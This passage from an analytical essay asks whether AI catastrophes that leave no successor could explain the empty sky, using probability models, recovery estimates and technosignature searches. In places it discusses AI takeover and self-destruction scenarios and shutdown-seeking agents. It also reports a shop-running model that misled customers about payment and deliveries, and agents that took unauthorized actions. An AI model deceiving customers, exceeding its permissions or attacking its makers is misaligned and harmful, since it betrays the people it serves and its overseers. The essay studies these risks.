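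The most worrying possibility Goldstein and Robinson mention, which a reviewer suggested, is an AI that regards all its copies and similar versions as itself. It might try to destroy the whole world to make sure that all of them were permanently off. Unlike most misaligned AIs, it would want to leave no successor. However, it would have to find every hidden copy, and it would have no reason to destroy unrelated AIs once they could no longer restart it. It might also have built helpers that did not share its goal, though Goldstein and Robinson expect it to avoid this because such helpers could be dangerous to it as well.

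An AI could also come to want to be shut down by accident. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proved three theorems suggesting that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to cause or prevent their shutdown button being pressed, even when they have to give something up to do so. But developers would probably notice an AI that kept trying to switch itself off, and replace it with one that did more work.

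### A physics experiment that destroys the planet

An experiment that accidentally destroyed the planet would end both the AI and any of its makers who were still alive. Pulling the Earth apart against its own gravity would take about as much energy as the Sun gives off in a week, far more than an ordinary explosion releases. The experiment would have to start a self-sustaining process.

Physicists have considered whether particle colliders could destroy the Earth, such as by creating a tiny black hole that swallows it or a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that converts ordinary matter into more of itself. There is no evidence that either could happen. Cosmic rays have struck the Earth and Moon for billions of years at higher energies than any collider can reach, without destroying either. An AI could create conditions that do not occur in nature, but only by going well beyond present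 experiments.

A third possibility, vacuum decay, would probably spread beyond the planet where it began. If empty space is not in its most stable state, a disturbance might create a bubble of more stable space that expands at almost the speed of light and destroys everything in its path. Like an AI expanding at that speed, the bubble would arrive with almost no warning. If civilizations often triggered vacuum decay, a bubble from an older civilization would probably have reached us already.

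An AI that had taken many risks and survived might underestimate this danger. Suppose it initially thinks a type of experiment is equally likely to be safe or to have a 10% chance of destroying it each time. After surviving 20 of these experiments, it would put the chance that they are safe at 89%. This is reasonable, but if the experiments are dangerous, it would find out only when one destroyed it. Martin and colleagues proved that AIXI eventually comes to expect no risk from the actions it is taking, even when the true risk is above zero. It may still recognise that some action it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

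Unlike most of the other failures, this one could be universal. Physics is the same everywhere, so civilizations with very different minds and machines might all try the same fatal experiment. But any AI that suspected a danger could do the experiment far from home, or first build an outpost that could survive alone. For the failure to be widespread, the experiment would have to look harmless to almost every AI and be attractive enough to try before any of them left their planet. The makers could also carry out the experiment themselves, without an AI.

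### How narrow is the band of competence?

An AI might be capable enough to destroy its makers but too unreliable to survive without them. It could run power stations and factories in ordinary conditions, then make a fatal mistake in a situation it wasn't trained for. Such an AI would never have been self-sufficient by Cotra's definition, which requires that it could keep going indefinitely. This case differs from an AI dooming itself by attacking too early, because the AI has adequate machinery and fails through poor judgement.

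Today's agents give some idea of how this could happen. In Vending-Bench, a 2025 test by Andon Labs, language models ran a simulated vending-machine business. The best made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs in which it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got sidetracked, and it rarely recovered. Andon Labs found no clear link between these breakdowns and how full the model's working memory was. Anthropic then let a Claude model run a small shop in its office for about a month. The model lost money, told customers to pay into an account it had made up, and claimed it would deliver goods in person.

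Newer models have replaced all of these, so the tests are a poor guide to how often agents fail now. But they show that an agent can be competent most of the time and still fail to recover from one confused episode. The unauthorized actions that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 suggest that agents may be able to do serious harm before they are reliable enough to keep themselves running.

A simple model gives an idea of how wide this band of competence is. Suppose an AI needs 100 difficult steps to destroy its makers and 1,000 more to keep itself running until it has spread to another star. Each step has the same independent chance of a fatal mistake.

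| Chance of a fatal mistake per step | Chance of destroying its makers | Share of winners that survive afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5% | practically none |
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% |

The chance of a fatal mistake per step has to be between about 0.7% and 2.3% for at least 10% of attacks to succeed and 99.9% of the winners to fail later. If that chance halved every year as AI improved, AI would pass through this range in less than two years. If survival took 10,000 steps, the lower limit would fall to about 0.07%, and AI would take about five years to pass through the range.

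The band could be wider than this, because wrecking a civilization may well be much easier than running an industrial planet. It could also be wider because people might hand over so much control that a takeover would require very few difficult steps.

But the model probably exaggerates how many winners would die, because its risk per step never falls. An AI with no enemies can work slowly and learn from mistakes that do not kill it. As it builds more sites, each mistake also affects a smaller part of the whole. If its risk of a fatal mistake started at 10% a year and halved every ten years, about 76% of such AIs would eventually die. For 99.9% to die, the risk would have to start at about 48% a year.

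Civilizations would also have to lose control when their AI was capable enough to destroy them but not to survive as their successor. A less capable AI would usually fail to destroy its makers, who could learn from the attack or build a stronger AI, while an AI above this range would often become a successor. This kind of failure could end 99.9% of civilizations without leaving a successor only if almost all of them lost control during the same few years of AI development.

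## Whether survivors or a later species would start again

If survivors or a later species rebuild, a catastrophe that leaves no AI successor only delays expansion into space, so it does not explain why we see no other civilizations. Plants and animals on Earth probably have at least another 900 million years. A recovery that took 10,000 years would take about 0.001% of that time. Even a civilization that collapsed a hundred times, and took 10,000 years to rebuild each time, would reach the stars only a million years late, which is negligible because many stars are so much older than the Sun.

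To act as a filter, the catastrophe has to stop both the survivors and any species that evolves after them.

### How many people would have to survive

Luisa Rodriguez, a researcher funded by the Forethought Foundation, examined in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum whether the survivors of a collapse would die out within about a generation. She put the minimum viable population, the smallest group with enough genetic diversity to repopulate the planet, at 100 to 1,000 people. Even a smaller group might recover. The roughly ten million Ashkenazi Jews alive today descend from some 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. Rodriguez guessed that a catastrophe would have to kill between 99.999% and 99.9999% of people, leaving 80,000 to 8,000 alive, before extinction became more likely than not.

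Survivors scattered across many groups are unlikely to all die out by chance. Suppose eight million people are left in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that they all die out is 0.99^800, or about one in 3,000. With eight groups of a million, that chance rises to 92%, but Rodriguez did not find it plausible that a group of a million people would be so likely to die out.

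These numbers could be wrong if a single cause threatens every group, as with the backup sites of warring AIs. A drought might kill only one group, but mirror bacteria or an unlivable climate could reach them all. Rodriguez acknowledged that the calculation understates the risk if the groups' fates are linked. She also worried that fear of infection might keep survivors apart, in groups too small to last.

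Many survivors would have little idea how to feed themselves. More than a hundred members of the Franklin expedition slowly died in the Arctic because they could not hunt as the local Inuit did. But leftover food and supplies could keep some people alive for one to ten years while they learned, and one to two billion people are already subsistence farmers.

### Whether industry would return

Survivors who never rebuilt industry would be no easier to detect from other star systems than an extinct species. In a draft written in 2019 and 2020, Rodriguez considered a pessimistic case in which the survivors' descendants live by hunting and gathering and have to repeat both the agricultural and the industrial revolution.

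Farming began separately in several regions after the last glacial period ended about 11,700 years ago, so it would probably begin again in a suitable climate. Industrialization started only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. Some historians think Rome or Song-dynasty China came close to industrializing, while others think Britain had a rare combination of coal, high wages and a culture of invention. British methods spread too quickly for anyone else to invent them independently, so there is no second case to help decide between these views.

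Rodriguez guessed that if history were rerun, industry would appear about 10,000 years after farming on average, or 90,000 years on pessimistic assumptions. Survivors would have several advantages over the first farmers. They could melt down scrap metal before they learned to smelt ore, and use salvaged precision screws, which originally took 200 to 300 years to perfect, to make more. Books could last for centuries in a dry climate, and about 80,000 of the world's 2.6 million libraries are in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war.

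Allowing for these advantages, she estimated that recovery would take 100 to 3,700 years, or 1,000 to 33,000 on the pessimistic assumptions. Much of the reduction in time came from a guess, which she called very speculative, that surviving institutions and values would make recovery five to ten times faster.

Rodriguez then put the odds of recovery between 97% and 99.99%. This range assumes that recovery is a matter of time, and it accounts only for the risk that a natural disaster would kill everyone first, at a rate of one in 870,000 a year. When she published the draft, she warned that parts of it were probably substantially wrong and said she had come to think lasting stagnation somewhat more likely.

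Energy may be the biggest obstacle, because people have already burned much of the most accessible coal. Rodriguez replied that one American surface mine produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice Britain's output in 1850, and that charcoal could replace some coal. Lewis Dartnell, an astrobiologist who wrote a book on rebuilding civilization, is less confident. Long Now's *how hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch* quotes him on whether industry could arise without fossil fuels: "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult." He thought the best prospect was to burn wood for heat and use renewable electricity, but only for a fairly small population that could still build efficient steam turbines.

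Long Now also describes how the designer Thomas Thwaites tried to build a toaster from raw materials. He smelted the ore himself, and his toaster worked for thirty seconds. Survivors could start with scrap instead, but some metal is lost every time people use and recycle it. Rodriguez doubted that there would be enough resources for many recoveries.

The essay *irrecoverable collapse* argues that a population does not automatically grow back and that technological progress depends on having enough people, so a small population might stay small and poor. It also asks whether the Scientific Revolution was inevitable or lucky. A commenter on *fruit picking as an existential risk* complains that people who study existential risk dismiss the difficulty of recovery over long periods without much argument.

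The critics have good reason to distrust odds of 99.99%, but stagnation acts as a filter only if it lasts until the survivors' descendants die out. If industry and natural extinction each occur at a constant rate, with average waits of *W* and *L* years, the chance that industry comes first is *L*/(*L* + *W*). With Rodriguez's pessimistic 90,000 years for *W* and 870,000 for *L*, the chance is about 91%, even without help from books or scrap. The average wait for industry would have to be about 86 million years to reduce this chance to 1%.

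A changed climate could make the wait much longer, which was the main reason Rodriguez became more pessimistic. Extreme warming could make farming harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures might take hundreds of thousands of years to return to today's levels. If people had to wait 300,000 years to farm, natural disasters would have about a 29% chance of wiping them out first, assuming the same extinction rate. A harsh climate could therefore prevent many recoveries, but probably not nearly all.

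### How long a later species would have

If humans died out but other animals survived, another species might eventually build a civilization. The Sun limits the time available because it is slowly getting brighter. As the Earth warms, rocks weather faster and remove carbon dioxide from the air, until plants no longer have enough for photosynthesis.

Estimates of how much longer photosynthesis will last on Earth have grown considerably. According to the *White Paper on Phototrophic Biosignatures* (2026), scientists estimated about 100 million years in 1982 and about a billion in 1992. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024) found that if weathering depends only weakly on temperature, the fall in carbon dioxide slows and temporarily reverses. In that case, land plants survive for another 1.6 to 1.86 billion years, until heat kills them. *Seafloor Weathering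 and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan* (2025) describes 1.86 billion years as plausible and more than about a billion as very likely. The climate simulations in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* (2026) gave a maximum of about 1.8 billion years.

Animals may have less time because they also need oxygen. *The future lifespan of Earth's oxygenated atmosphere* (2021) predicted that the air would remain rich in oxygen for less than 1.5 billion years. *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (2020) used 0.9 billion years as the limit for intelligent life, and noted that mammals and birds would disappear first because they need the most oxygen. Even 0.9 billion years is more than 13 times the 66 million years since the dinosaurs died out, and is long enough for some new coal and oil to form and for erosion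 to expose fresh ores.

### Whether another technological species would evolve

Intelligence has evolved more than once. Apes, elephants, dolphins, crows, parrots and octopuses can all solve unfamiliar problems. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had a very simple nervous system, so the two lineages developed complex brains separately. But only the human lineage learned to control fire and work metal. Elephants and dolphins have had large brains for millions of years without developing similar technology, and living in water would make it hard for even a very intelligent dolphin to light a fire.

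The physicist Brandon Carter made the best-known case that the key steps are rare. In his 1983 "hard-steps" model, intelligent life depends on several unlikely evolutionary changes. *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2019) explains that each would typically take much longer than the 5 to 10 billion years over which stars evolve. Most planets would therefore never complete them. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) concludes that if just one step is this hard, intelligent life will be very rare, even on favourable planets.

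The habitable time Earth has left can help estimate the number of hard steps. On the rare planets where all *n* steps happen within a habitable period of length *T*, they tend to spread out across it, leaving an average of *T*/(*n* + 1) after the last one. If Earth has 0.9 billion years left out of 5.3 billion, *n* is about five. If it has 1.86 billion left, *n* is two or three. This estimate is rough at best because it relies on one planet.

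*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) challenges the model, arguing that the evolution of something like humans was more predictable than Carter thought. Evolution may have had to wait for the environment to change, for example for oxygen to build up, and then moved fairly quickly. A step that happened only once may not have been unlikely, because the first species to fill a role can prevent others from evolving into it, much as Britain's industrial revolution left no room for an independent one elsewhere.

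If humans went extinct, complex cells, sex and animals with brains would still exist unless the catastrophe had also ruined the biosphere, so evolution would not have to start from the beginning. Whether another species would build machines then depends mainly on how long it takes for one to evolve from clever animals. If the average wait is *τ* years, the chance that this happens within 900 million years is 1 − exp(−900 million/*τ*).

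| Average wait for a technological species | Chance within 900 million years |
|---|---|
| 100 million years | 99.99% |
| 1 billion years | 59% |
| 10 billion years | 9% |
| 100 billion years | 0.9% |

Nobody knows which row is right, but the lower rows weaken the case that AI is the Great Filter. If clever animals almost never evolve into a second technological species on Earth, they should rarely evolve into a first one on other planets, which would leave fewer civilizations for AI to destroy. Each tenfold drop in the chance of re-evolution shifts roughly a factor of ten of the filter from AI to biology.

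### The chance of eventual success

Let *p* be the chance that an attempt at civilization collapses before it spreads through space, and *r* the chance of recovery through survivors or a later species after a collapse. If survivors recover 80% of the time, and a later species arises in half of the remaining cases, then *r* = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

The first attempt succeeds with probability 1 − *p*. A second attempt happens only if the first collapses and somebody recovers, which has probability *pr*, so the chance of succeeding on the second attempt is *pr*(1 − *p*). For the third it is (*pr*)²(1 − *p*), and so on. Adding all of these gives

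(1 − *p*)(1 + *pr* + (*pr*)² + …) = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *pr*)

If *p* is 0.99 and *r* is 0.9, the result is 0.01/0.109, or about 9%. A disaster that ends 99% of attempts therefore removes only about 91% of civilizations. A civilization would make about nine attempts on average, which would take about 300,000 years if each recovery took 33,000.

| Chance of recovery, *r* | Eventual success if 99% of attempts collapse | Eventual success if 99.9% collapse |
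|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 99% | 50% | 9% |
| 99.9% | 91% | 50% |

A 50% chance of recovery adds little to the chance of eventual success, but a 99% chance adds a great deal, so the disagreement between Rodriguez and her critics matters. If she is right, even a very dangerous technology would permanently stop only some civilizations. Recovery would help less if a planet's fuels and ores allowed only three attempts in total, which would cut the chance of eventual success in the main example from 9% to 2.7%.

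The formula also assumes that *p* is the same for every civilization and every attempt. Suppose 99% of species are so reckless that they fail every time, while 1% always succeed. The average *p* for first attempts is still 0.99, but repeated recoveries by the same species would never raise the success rate above 1%, though a later species might be less reckless.

### Whether the next attempt would fail the same way

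Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, considered the use of nuclear weapons to destroy the world's AI laboratories and electronics. They thought that technological civilization would probably recover and become able to build AI again, so the danger would return, although the chaos might instead cause extinction. The competitive pressures that made the first civilization rush to build AI could also return.

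Survivors might refuse to build technology again. Rodriguez doubted that this would last, because every group would have to refuse for as long as people existed, despite the obvious benefits of using it. Enforcing a worldwide ban would probably require advanced weapons and surveillance. Giving up only AI would be easier, and a society that did so might still reach other stars, though probably more slowly.

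Even partial learning would help a great deal. If the chance of collapse falls from 99% on the first attempt to 90% on every later one, the chance of eventual success rises from 9% to 48%, with *r* still at 0.9. But survivors can learn only if they understand what caused the disaster. People who lived through an engineered plague might never find out that AI had helped to make it, even though they could still have textbooks on building AI.

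Leftover machines would matter mainly in a quick recovery, because even ten million AI chips would wear out within about three centuries at a loss of 5% a year. Chips in storage might last longer. The software could outlast them if somebody had saved it on a durable medium. *Irrecoverable collapse* notes that engineers have shown that quartz glass and dehydrated DNA can store data. A society that restored such an AI might get help with rebuilding. But it might also have a dangerous AI long before it had robots that could keep the AI running, which would lengthen the period in which another catastrophe could leave no successor.

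Books would not stay readable for a species that evolved millions of years later, but a message made to last might. Christiano (2018), in *Sending a message to the future*, suggested leaving carefully chosen messages for such a species. He roughly calculated that a programme costing about $10 million could reduce the harm of extinctions not caused by AI by about one part in 300. Messages could also be left in case an AI killed everyone and then stopped working, and a warning about AI would be an obvious thing to include. The warning could only help if the new species found and understood it before building an AI of its own.

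## Whether telescopes could detect civilizations that died this way

If AI often destroys civilizations and leaves no successor, some nearby planets may still hold their remains. Radio signals stop soon after a collapse, so a search for dead civilizations has to look for other technosignatures, which are signs of technology detectable from far away. Buildings, satellites and industrial gases can outlast the people who made them. *Persistence of Technosignatures* (2019) points out that the Great Pyramid has already outlasted the civilization that built it.

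### What each disaster would look like

Stevens, Forgan and O'Malley James (2015), in *Observational Signatures of Self-Destructive Civilisations*, used Earth as a test case to work out what astronomers might see after a civilization destroyed itself. They did not consider AI as a cause, but the disasters they studied include nuclear war and engineered disease.

A nuclear war would give off a flash of gamma rays, which existing detectors could pick up only if it happened very close to us. The world's arsenal holds about 10^19 joules, while gamma-ray bursts in distant galaxies release about 10^44. Stevens and colleagues calculated that if every weapon went off at once, the flash would have to be about as close as Saturn to look as bright as a fairly near burst. A war outside the solar system would have to release at least a billion times more energy for us to detect it.

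Fallout might be easier to detect. Its radiation would ionise the air, and oxygen would glow green, perhaps ten times as brightly as usual, for several years. Astronomers with a very sensitive telescope could look for the glow by measuring how much light disappears when the planet passes behind its star. The explosions would also produce nitrogen oxides that destroy ozone, and ultraviolet observations could reveal the loss. But dust could hide these changes, and an asteroid impact can raise just as much dust. So astronomers would need to see several changes in quick succession, preferably on a planet they had observed before the war.

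The glow could also be much fainter than this. Stevens and colleagues assumed fallout equivalent to one 25-kilotonne weapon per square kilometre of land, but their figure for the arsenal, six million kilotonnes, is about 0.04 kilotonnes per square kilometre, some 600 times less.

An engineered pandemic would leave billions of bodies to rot. Bacteria would release methanethiol, a sulphur gas that sunlight quickly breaks down, partly into ethane. An infrared telescope could detect the ethane if there were enough of it, but ethane lasts less than a year in air like ours. If the disease killed only people, astronomers would have to be watching within a year. If it killed all animals, there would be about a hundred times as much dead matter, and the gases would keep entering the air for around 30 years. Any surviving scavengers would weaken the signal.

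Runaway replicators, the "grey goo" scenario, would turn living matter into tiny machines. Stevens and colleagues supposed that the replicators consumed a quarter of Earth's biomass and left dunes of artificial dust. Such a surface looks brightest when the light comes from directly behind the observer, because the grains then hide their own shadows. The Moon brightens by about 40% for this reason. Precise measurements of a planet's brightness just before it passed behind its star might show this brightening. Wind and rivers would take several thousand years to carry the dust to the seabed. The replicators would also have to stop working for this scenario to leave no successor.

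Satellites that nobody steers would collide, their fragments would hit other satellites, and the debris could form a ring around the planet. The ring might last up to 100,000 years and would slightly change how the star dimmed when the planet crossed in front of it. Stevens and colleagues thought existing instruments could not detect such a ring around an Earth-sized planet. A ring would also be ambiguous evidence of a dead civilization, because rings can form naturally and a civilization might survive the loss of its satellites.

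### How brief the signals are

If a signal lasts *D* years and astronomers observe the planet at a random moment in a period of *T* years that includes the signal, their chance of detecting it is *D*/*T*. Planetary systems last for billions of years, and the chance of detecting a 100-year signal at a random moment in a billion years is one in ten million.

Some industrial gases stay in the atmosphere much longer than the gases a pandemic would produce. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) gives lifetimes of about 140 years for CFC-12, once a common refrigerant, and about 50,000 years for carbon tetrafluoride.

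| Remains | Approximate duration | Chance of catching them in a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| Ethane, if a disease kills only people | 1 year | 1 in a billion |
| Glow from nuclear fallout | 5 years | 1 in 200 million |
| Gases, if a disease kills all animals | 30 years | 1 in 33 million |
| CFC-12 | 140 years | 1 in 7 million |
| Replicator dust | 5,000 years | 1 in 200,000 |
| Carbon tetrafluoride | 50,000 years | 1 in 20,000 |
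| Ring of orbital debris | 100,000 years at most | 1 in 10,000 at best |

Heavier pollution would stay detectable only a little longer, because these gases decay exponentially. If CFC-12 started at ten times the lowest detectable level, it would stay detectable for about 320 years.

Astronomers would be more likely to detect most of these civilizations while they were alive than after they died. Human industry has already lasted about 300 years, longer than the signal from any of the wars or diseases above would last. Even so, *The Case for Technosignatures* (2022) estimates that Earth has had detectable technology for only a ten-millionth to a millionth of the history of life.

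### Remains that last longer

*Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures* (2021) recommends searching for the most durable signs, such as interstellar probes and megastructures (artificial objects on the scale of a star or planet). A civilization that died soon after inventing AI would probably have built few of them. Humans, for example, have sent only a handful of spacecraft out of the solar system.

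Even megastructures need maintenance. *Dust to Dust* (Lacki, 2026) considers swarms of collectors or mirrors around a star. If nobody steers them, their orbits begin to cross, and each collision produces fragments that cause more collisions. A swarm dense enough to capture most of a star's light would destroy itself almost immediately once its orbits became random. A sparse one at Earth's distance from a Sun-like star might last about a million years. Starlight would then blow the finest dust out of the system, and a few grains might land on a world like our Moon and survive for billions of years.

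Derelict satellites are more likely remains for a civilization like ours. Those in low orbits fall within decades, but those in geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above one point on the ground, could remain for tens of thousands of years. *Possible Photometric Signatures of Moderately Advanced Civilizations* (2018) proposed that a crowded belt of them might noticeably dim a star's light. *Earth Detecting Earth* (2025) estimates that Earth's belt is one million to ten million times less dense than earlier work had assumed, and classes it as undetectable from another star. Collisions might shorten the life of a denser belt. *Improved Analysis of Clarke Exobelt Detectability* (2019) cites an estimate that an active satellite in today's belt will collide with an object larger than a centimetre about every four years.

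Erosion, volcanoes and the movement of continents could remove all traces of a civilization on the ground after a million years or more, according to *Relative Likelihood of Success* (2018). In *The Silurian Hypothesis*, Schmidt and Frank (2018) asked whether geologists would know if an earlier species had built an industrial civilization on Earth, and thought there was little chance of finding objects more than about four million years old. Cities cover less than 1% of Earth's surface, and our industrial age may end up as a layer of sediment a few centimetres thick. Plutonium-244 and curium-247 from nuclear weapons or reactors would survive in that sediment for many millions of years, but finding them would require digging it up.

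Telescopes could detect one isotopic change, a shortage of deuterium in a planet's water. Deuterium is a heavy form of hydrogen that is plentiful in seawater and that some fusion reactors could burn. *Potential technosignature from anomalously low deuterium/hydrogen (D/H) in planetary water* (Catling, Krissansen-Totton and Robinson, 2024) calculates that a civilization using fusion could reduce the deuterium in its ocean below any known natural level. The shortage would remain for eons after the civilization died, but creating it would take a few hundred million years with an ocean like Earth's and about ten times the power humans may use next century. Even with an ocean a few per cent as large, it would take one to ten million years. A civilization that AI destroyed within a few centuries of industrializing would not leave this shortage behind.

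### What telescopes can reach

Today's telescopes cannot study the air of an Earth-like planet around a Sun-like star, but the James Webb Space Telescope can examine some planets that pass in front of small red stars. In *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Profitiliotis (2025) expect the first real opportunity to come with NASA's Habitable Worlds Observatory, which is targeted for launch in the 2040s. The observatory should directly photograph at least 25 potentially habitable planets.

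Haqq-Misra and colleagues simulated how ten possible future Earths would look to the telescope. The clearest sign of industry in its range was nitrogen dioxide from burning fuel combined with high levels of carbon dioxide. Nitrogen dioxide disappears within hours or days, so it would not help find a dead civilization.

CFCs, carbon tetrafluoride and the ethane from a pandemic absorb infrared light at wavelengths the observatory will not cover. The Large Interferometer for Exoplanets, a proposed group of space telescopes flying in formation, would cover them. In simulations of a ten-day observation from 33 light-years away, CFCs were potentially detectable on five of the future Earths, all with more than three times today's levels. Carbon tetrafluoride stood out on only one, where its level was about 125 times today's. A civilization like ours would therefore leave too little carbon tetrafluoride,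 the longest-lasting of these gases, for even this group of telescopes to detect.

A more speculative mission would send a telescope hundreds of times farther from the Sun than Earth is and use the Sun's gravity as a lens to map a planet's surface. It might detect large structures if they were still standing.

### What a search could show

O'Malley-James, quoted in Gizmodo's *How we could detect an alien apocalypse from Earth*, said that finding many self-destroyed civilizations would suggest that short lifetimes are common. Finding none could mean that civilizations last a long time, that intelligent life is rare or hiding, or that the remains have faded.

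Suppose that all 25 of the observatory's planets once had a civilization that died at a random moment in the past billion years, and that each left remains detectable for 100,000 years. The chance that any remains would still be detectable is only about 0.25%. Someone who thought this scenario and a complete absence of civilizations equally likely should lower the scenario's probability from 50% to 49.94% after an unsuccessful search. If the remains lasted 100 years, the chance would be one in 400,000, and an unsuccessful search would provide practically no evidence. The absence of expanding machines is much stronger evidence, because they would remain detectable.

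Blanco and colleagues argue that if many technosignatures last for millennia after a collapse, our failure to detect other civilizations is harder to explain by their fragility alone. This holds for civilizations that collapsed recently, and the simulations cover only 1,000 years. Remains that last ten thousand years would still be absent for almost all of a billion-year period.

A single confirmed find would be far more informative. If biology were so difficult that only one star in a billion trillion produced a civilization, there would be almost no chance of finding a second one among the nearest stars. The find would therefore be strong evidence that the early steps of evolution do not account for the whole Great Filter. It would also suggest that many other civilizations have died, because for every set of remains that lasts 100,000 years and is still detectable, there should be roughly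 10,000 others from the past billion years that have disappeared.

Astronomers should be more suspicious of a signal thought to last only a century than of a longer-lasting one. They would expect to find one such signal among 25 planets only if each planet had lost about 400,000 civilizations in a billion years. If they did find one, it would be easier to believe that the signal had a natural cause or lasts much longer than anyone thought.

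The first civilization that astronomers find might also be a poor guide to how civilizations usually die, because it may be in an unusually violent final phase. Kipping (2025), in *The Eschatian Hypothesis*, notes that giants make up fewer than 1% of stars but about a third of those visible to the naked eye, because they are bright. A source that is *k* times brighter is visible √*k* times farther away, in a volume of space *k*^(3/2) times larger. A "loud" phase that takes up, on average, a millionth of a civilization's life will therefore dominate the detections if it is more than 10,000 times brighter than the rest of that life.

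Kipping suggests that global nuclear war is the brightest signal humans could produce, but it may not be bright enough. In one of his examples, every civilization lasts 10,000 years and must release 1% of all the energy it ever uses during a loud phase of about four days. At humanity's 2021 rate of energy use, that 1% would be thousands of times the energy in the world's nuclear weapons.

Most remains would not reveal whether AI was responsible. Fallout would glow the same green whether a person or a program had ordered the launch, and ethane from rotting bodies would not show who had designed the disease. Astronomers might not even know whether anyone had died. Stevens and colleagues pointed out that long-lived CFCs without short-lived ones could mean that a civilization was extinct or that it had stopped making them, and a quiet AI successor that had stopped making them could leave the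 same evidence.

Haqq-Misra and colleagues thought a probe would be the most conclusive way to look for technology on another planet. At 1% of the speed of light, it would take about 3,300 years to travel 33 light-years. It would then need to find still-readable records, because ruined data centres would show only that the civilization had powerful computers.

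## Whether these routes are common enough to be the Great Filter

Telescopes are unlikely to show how often AI destroys civilizations, so the case that these catastrophes are the Great Filter depends on arguments about how common they are likely to be.

### Bostrom's test

Bostrom (2008) argued in *Where Are They?* that a danger can be the Great Filter only if it could plausibly destroy virtually every advanced civilization. A significant chance of destroying humanity is not enough. Asteroids and supervolcanoes fail this test because they strike at random. Even if they destroyed many civilizations, some would survive by luck, and any one of those could colonize the galaxy.

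Bostrom thought technological discoveries were better candidates for the Great Filter, because virtually all advanced civilizations might eventually discover some technology that almost always leads to disaster. His list of dangers included superintelligent AI with destructive goals, though an AI that survived and expanded could not be the filter, because we should be able to see it.

The case that most civilizations would invent AI seems stronger than the case that AI would destroy most of them. A species that builds rockets and radio telescopes has a lot to calculate, so it would probably keep improving its computers. But to leave no successor, an AI must cause the catastrophe before it can survive without its makers. At a risk of 1% a year, most civilizations would get through that period under either Cotra's or Lee's forecast.

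Few people have guessed how often this happens. According to a second-hand account of an online exchange in June 2026, Gavin Leech, a co-founder of the research firm Arb, guessed 20% for AI weapons that destroy the biosphere and 5% for a rushed takeover. Together these give a 25% chance of a disaster that leaves no AI. If ten civilizations each faced that chance independently, the chance that all ten would die this way would be about one in a million (0.25^10). One person's guess is weak evidence, but the conclusion would be much the same at 50%, where the chance would be about one in a thousand.

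### Measuring the filter in powers of ten

The chance that a star produces a visible civilization is the product of the chances of passing each step, so it is convenient to measure each step in powers of ten, which add. A danger that removes a share *f* of civilizations contributes

−log₁₀(1 − *f*)

Sotos's target was a filter of 24 powers of ten, one for each factor of ten in his count of stars.

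| Share of civilizations removed | Powers of ten | Share of a filter of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.12 | 0.5% |
| 50% | 0.3 | 1.3% |
| 90% | 1 | 4% |
| 99% | 2 | 8% |
| 99.9% | 3 | 12.5% |

Several independent dangers can together remove more civilizations than any one of them. If war, engineered disease, early attacks by AI and failures after a takeover each removed 90% of the civilizations that reached them, one civilization in 10,000 would survive all four, a reduction of 4 powers of ten. To account for all 24 powers of ten, each danger would have to remove all but one in a million. The reductions would be smaller if civilizations can recover and try again.

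If the early steps of evolution were so hard that only 1,000 civilizations ever arose, AI would need to contribute only a little over 3 powers of ten to the Great Filter to make silence more likely than not, but that would still mean destroying more than 99.9% of those civilizations.

This scale makes moderate dangers look smaller than they are. A contribution of 0.12 is a negligible part of 24, but it means each civilization has a one-in-four chance of dying. Hanson argues in his 2010 post *Beware Future Filters* that if a tenth of the filter, measured in powers of ten, is still ahead of us, humanity has less than a 1% chance of starting a visible wave of colonization. Someone could therefore believe that biology accounts for nine tenths of the filter and still expect humanity to fail to colonize visibly.

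### Why a shared cause changes the result

These calculations treat civilizations as independent, but all of them might face the same hidden danger. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI kills practically every civilization, and a 90% chance that it kills only a quarter of them. Among 1,000 civilizations, the chance that all die is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.25^1000

The second term is around 10^−602, so the total is almost exactly 10%. Using only the average death rate of 32.5% and treating each civilization's fate as independent would give about 10^−488. The average is misleading because the uncertain fact applies to all 1,000 civilizations at once.

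The same applies if someone knows so little about the death rate that they consider every value from 0 to 100% equally likely. The chance that all *n* civilizations die is then 1/(*n* + 1), which is one in eleven for ten civilizations and about one in a thousand for 1,000.

A figure such as Leech's 25% could therefore mean either a 25% chance that AI destroys every civilization and a 75% chance that it destroys none, or a separate 25% chance for each civilization. Humanity's odds are the same in both cases, but the chance that ten civilizations would all be destroyed is 25% in the first and about one in a million in the second. Only a shared cause, as in the first case, could plausibly explain why we see no signs of other civilizations.

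It would still have to compete with other explanations. Suppose that, before looking at the sky, someone thinks it equally likely that life is too rare to have produced any other civilization or that there are 1,000 others. In the second case, they give a 10% chance to the shared cause and 90% to a death rate of one in four. The empty sky practically eliminates the one-in-four case, since hundreds of civilizations should have survived:

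| Explanation | Before looking | After seeing an empty sky |
|---|---|---|
| Life is rare | 50% | 91% |
| Many civilizations, and AI kills practically all | 5% | 9% |
| Many civilizations, and AI kills a quarter | 45% | practically 0% |

Observing an empty sky nearly doubles the probability of the shared cause, but it remains only a tenth as likely as rare life. Both would leave the sky empty, so the observation cannot change the odds between them. Only evidence about AI or about how easily life evolves could favor the shared cause over rare life.

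### What could affect every civilization

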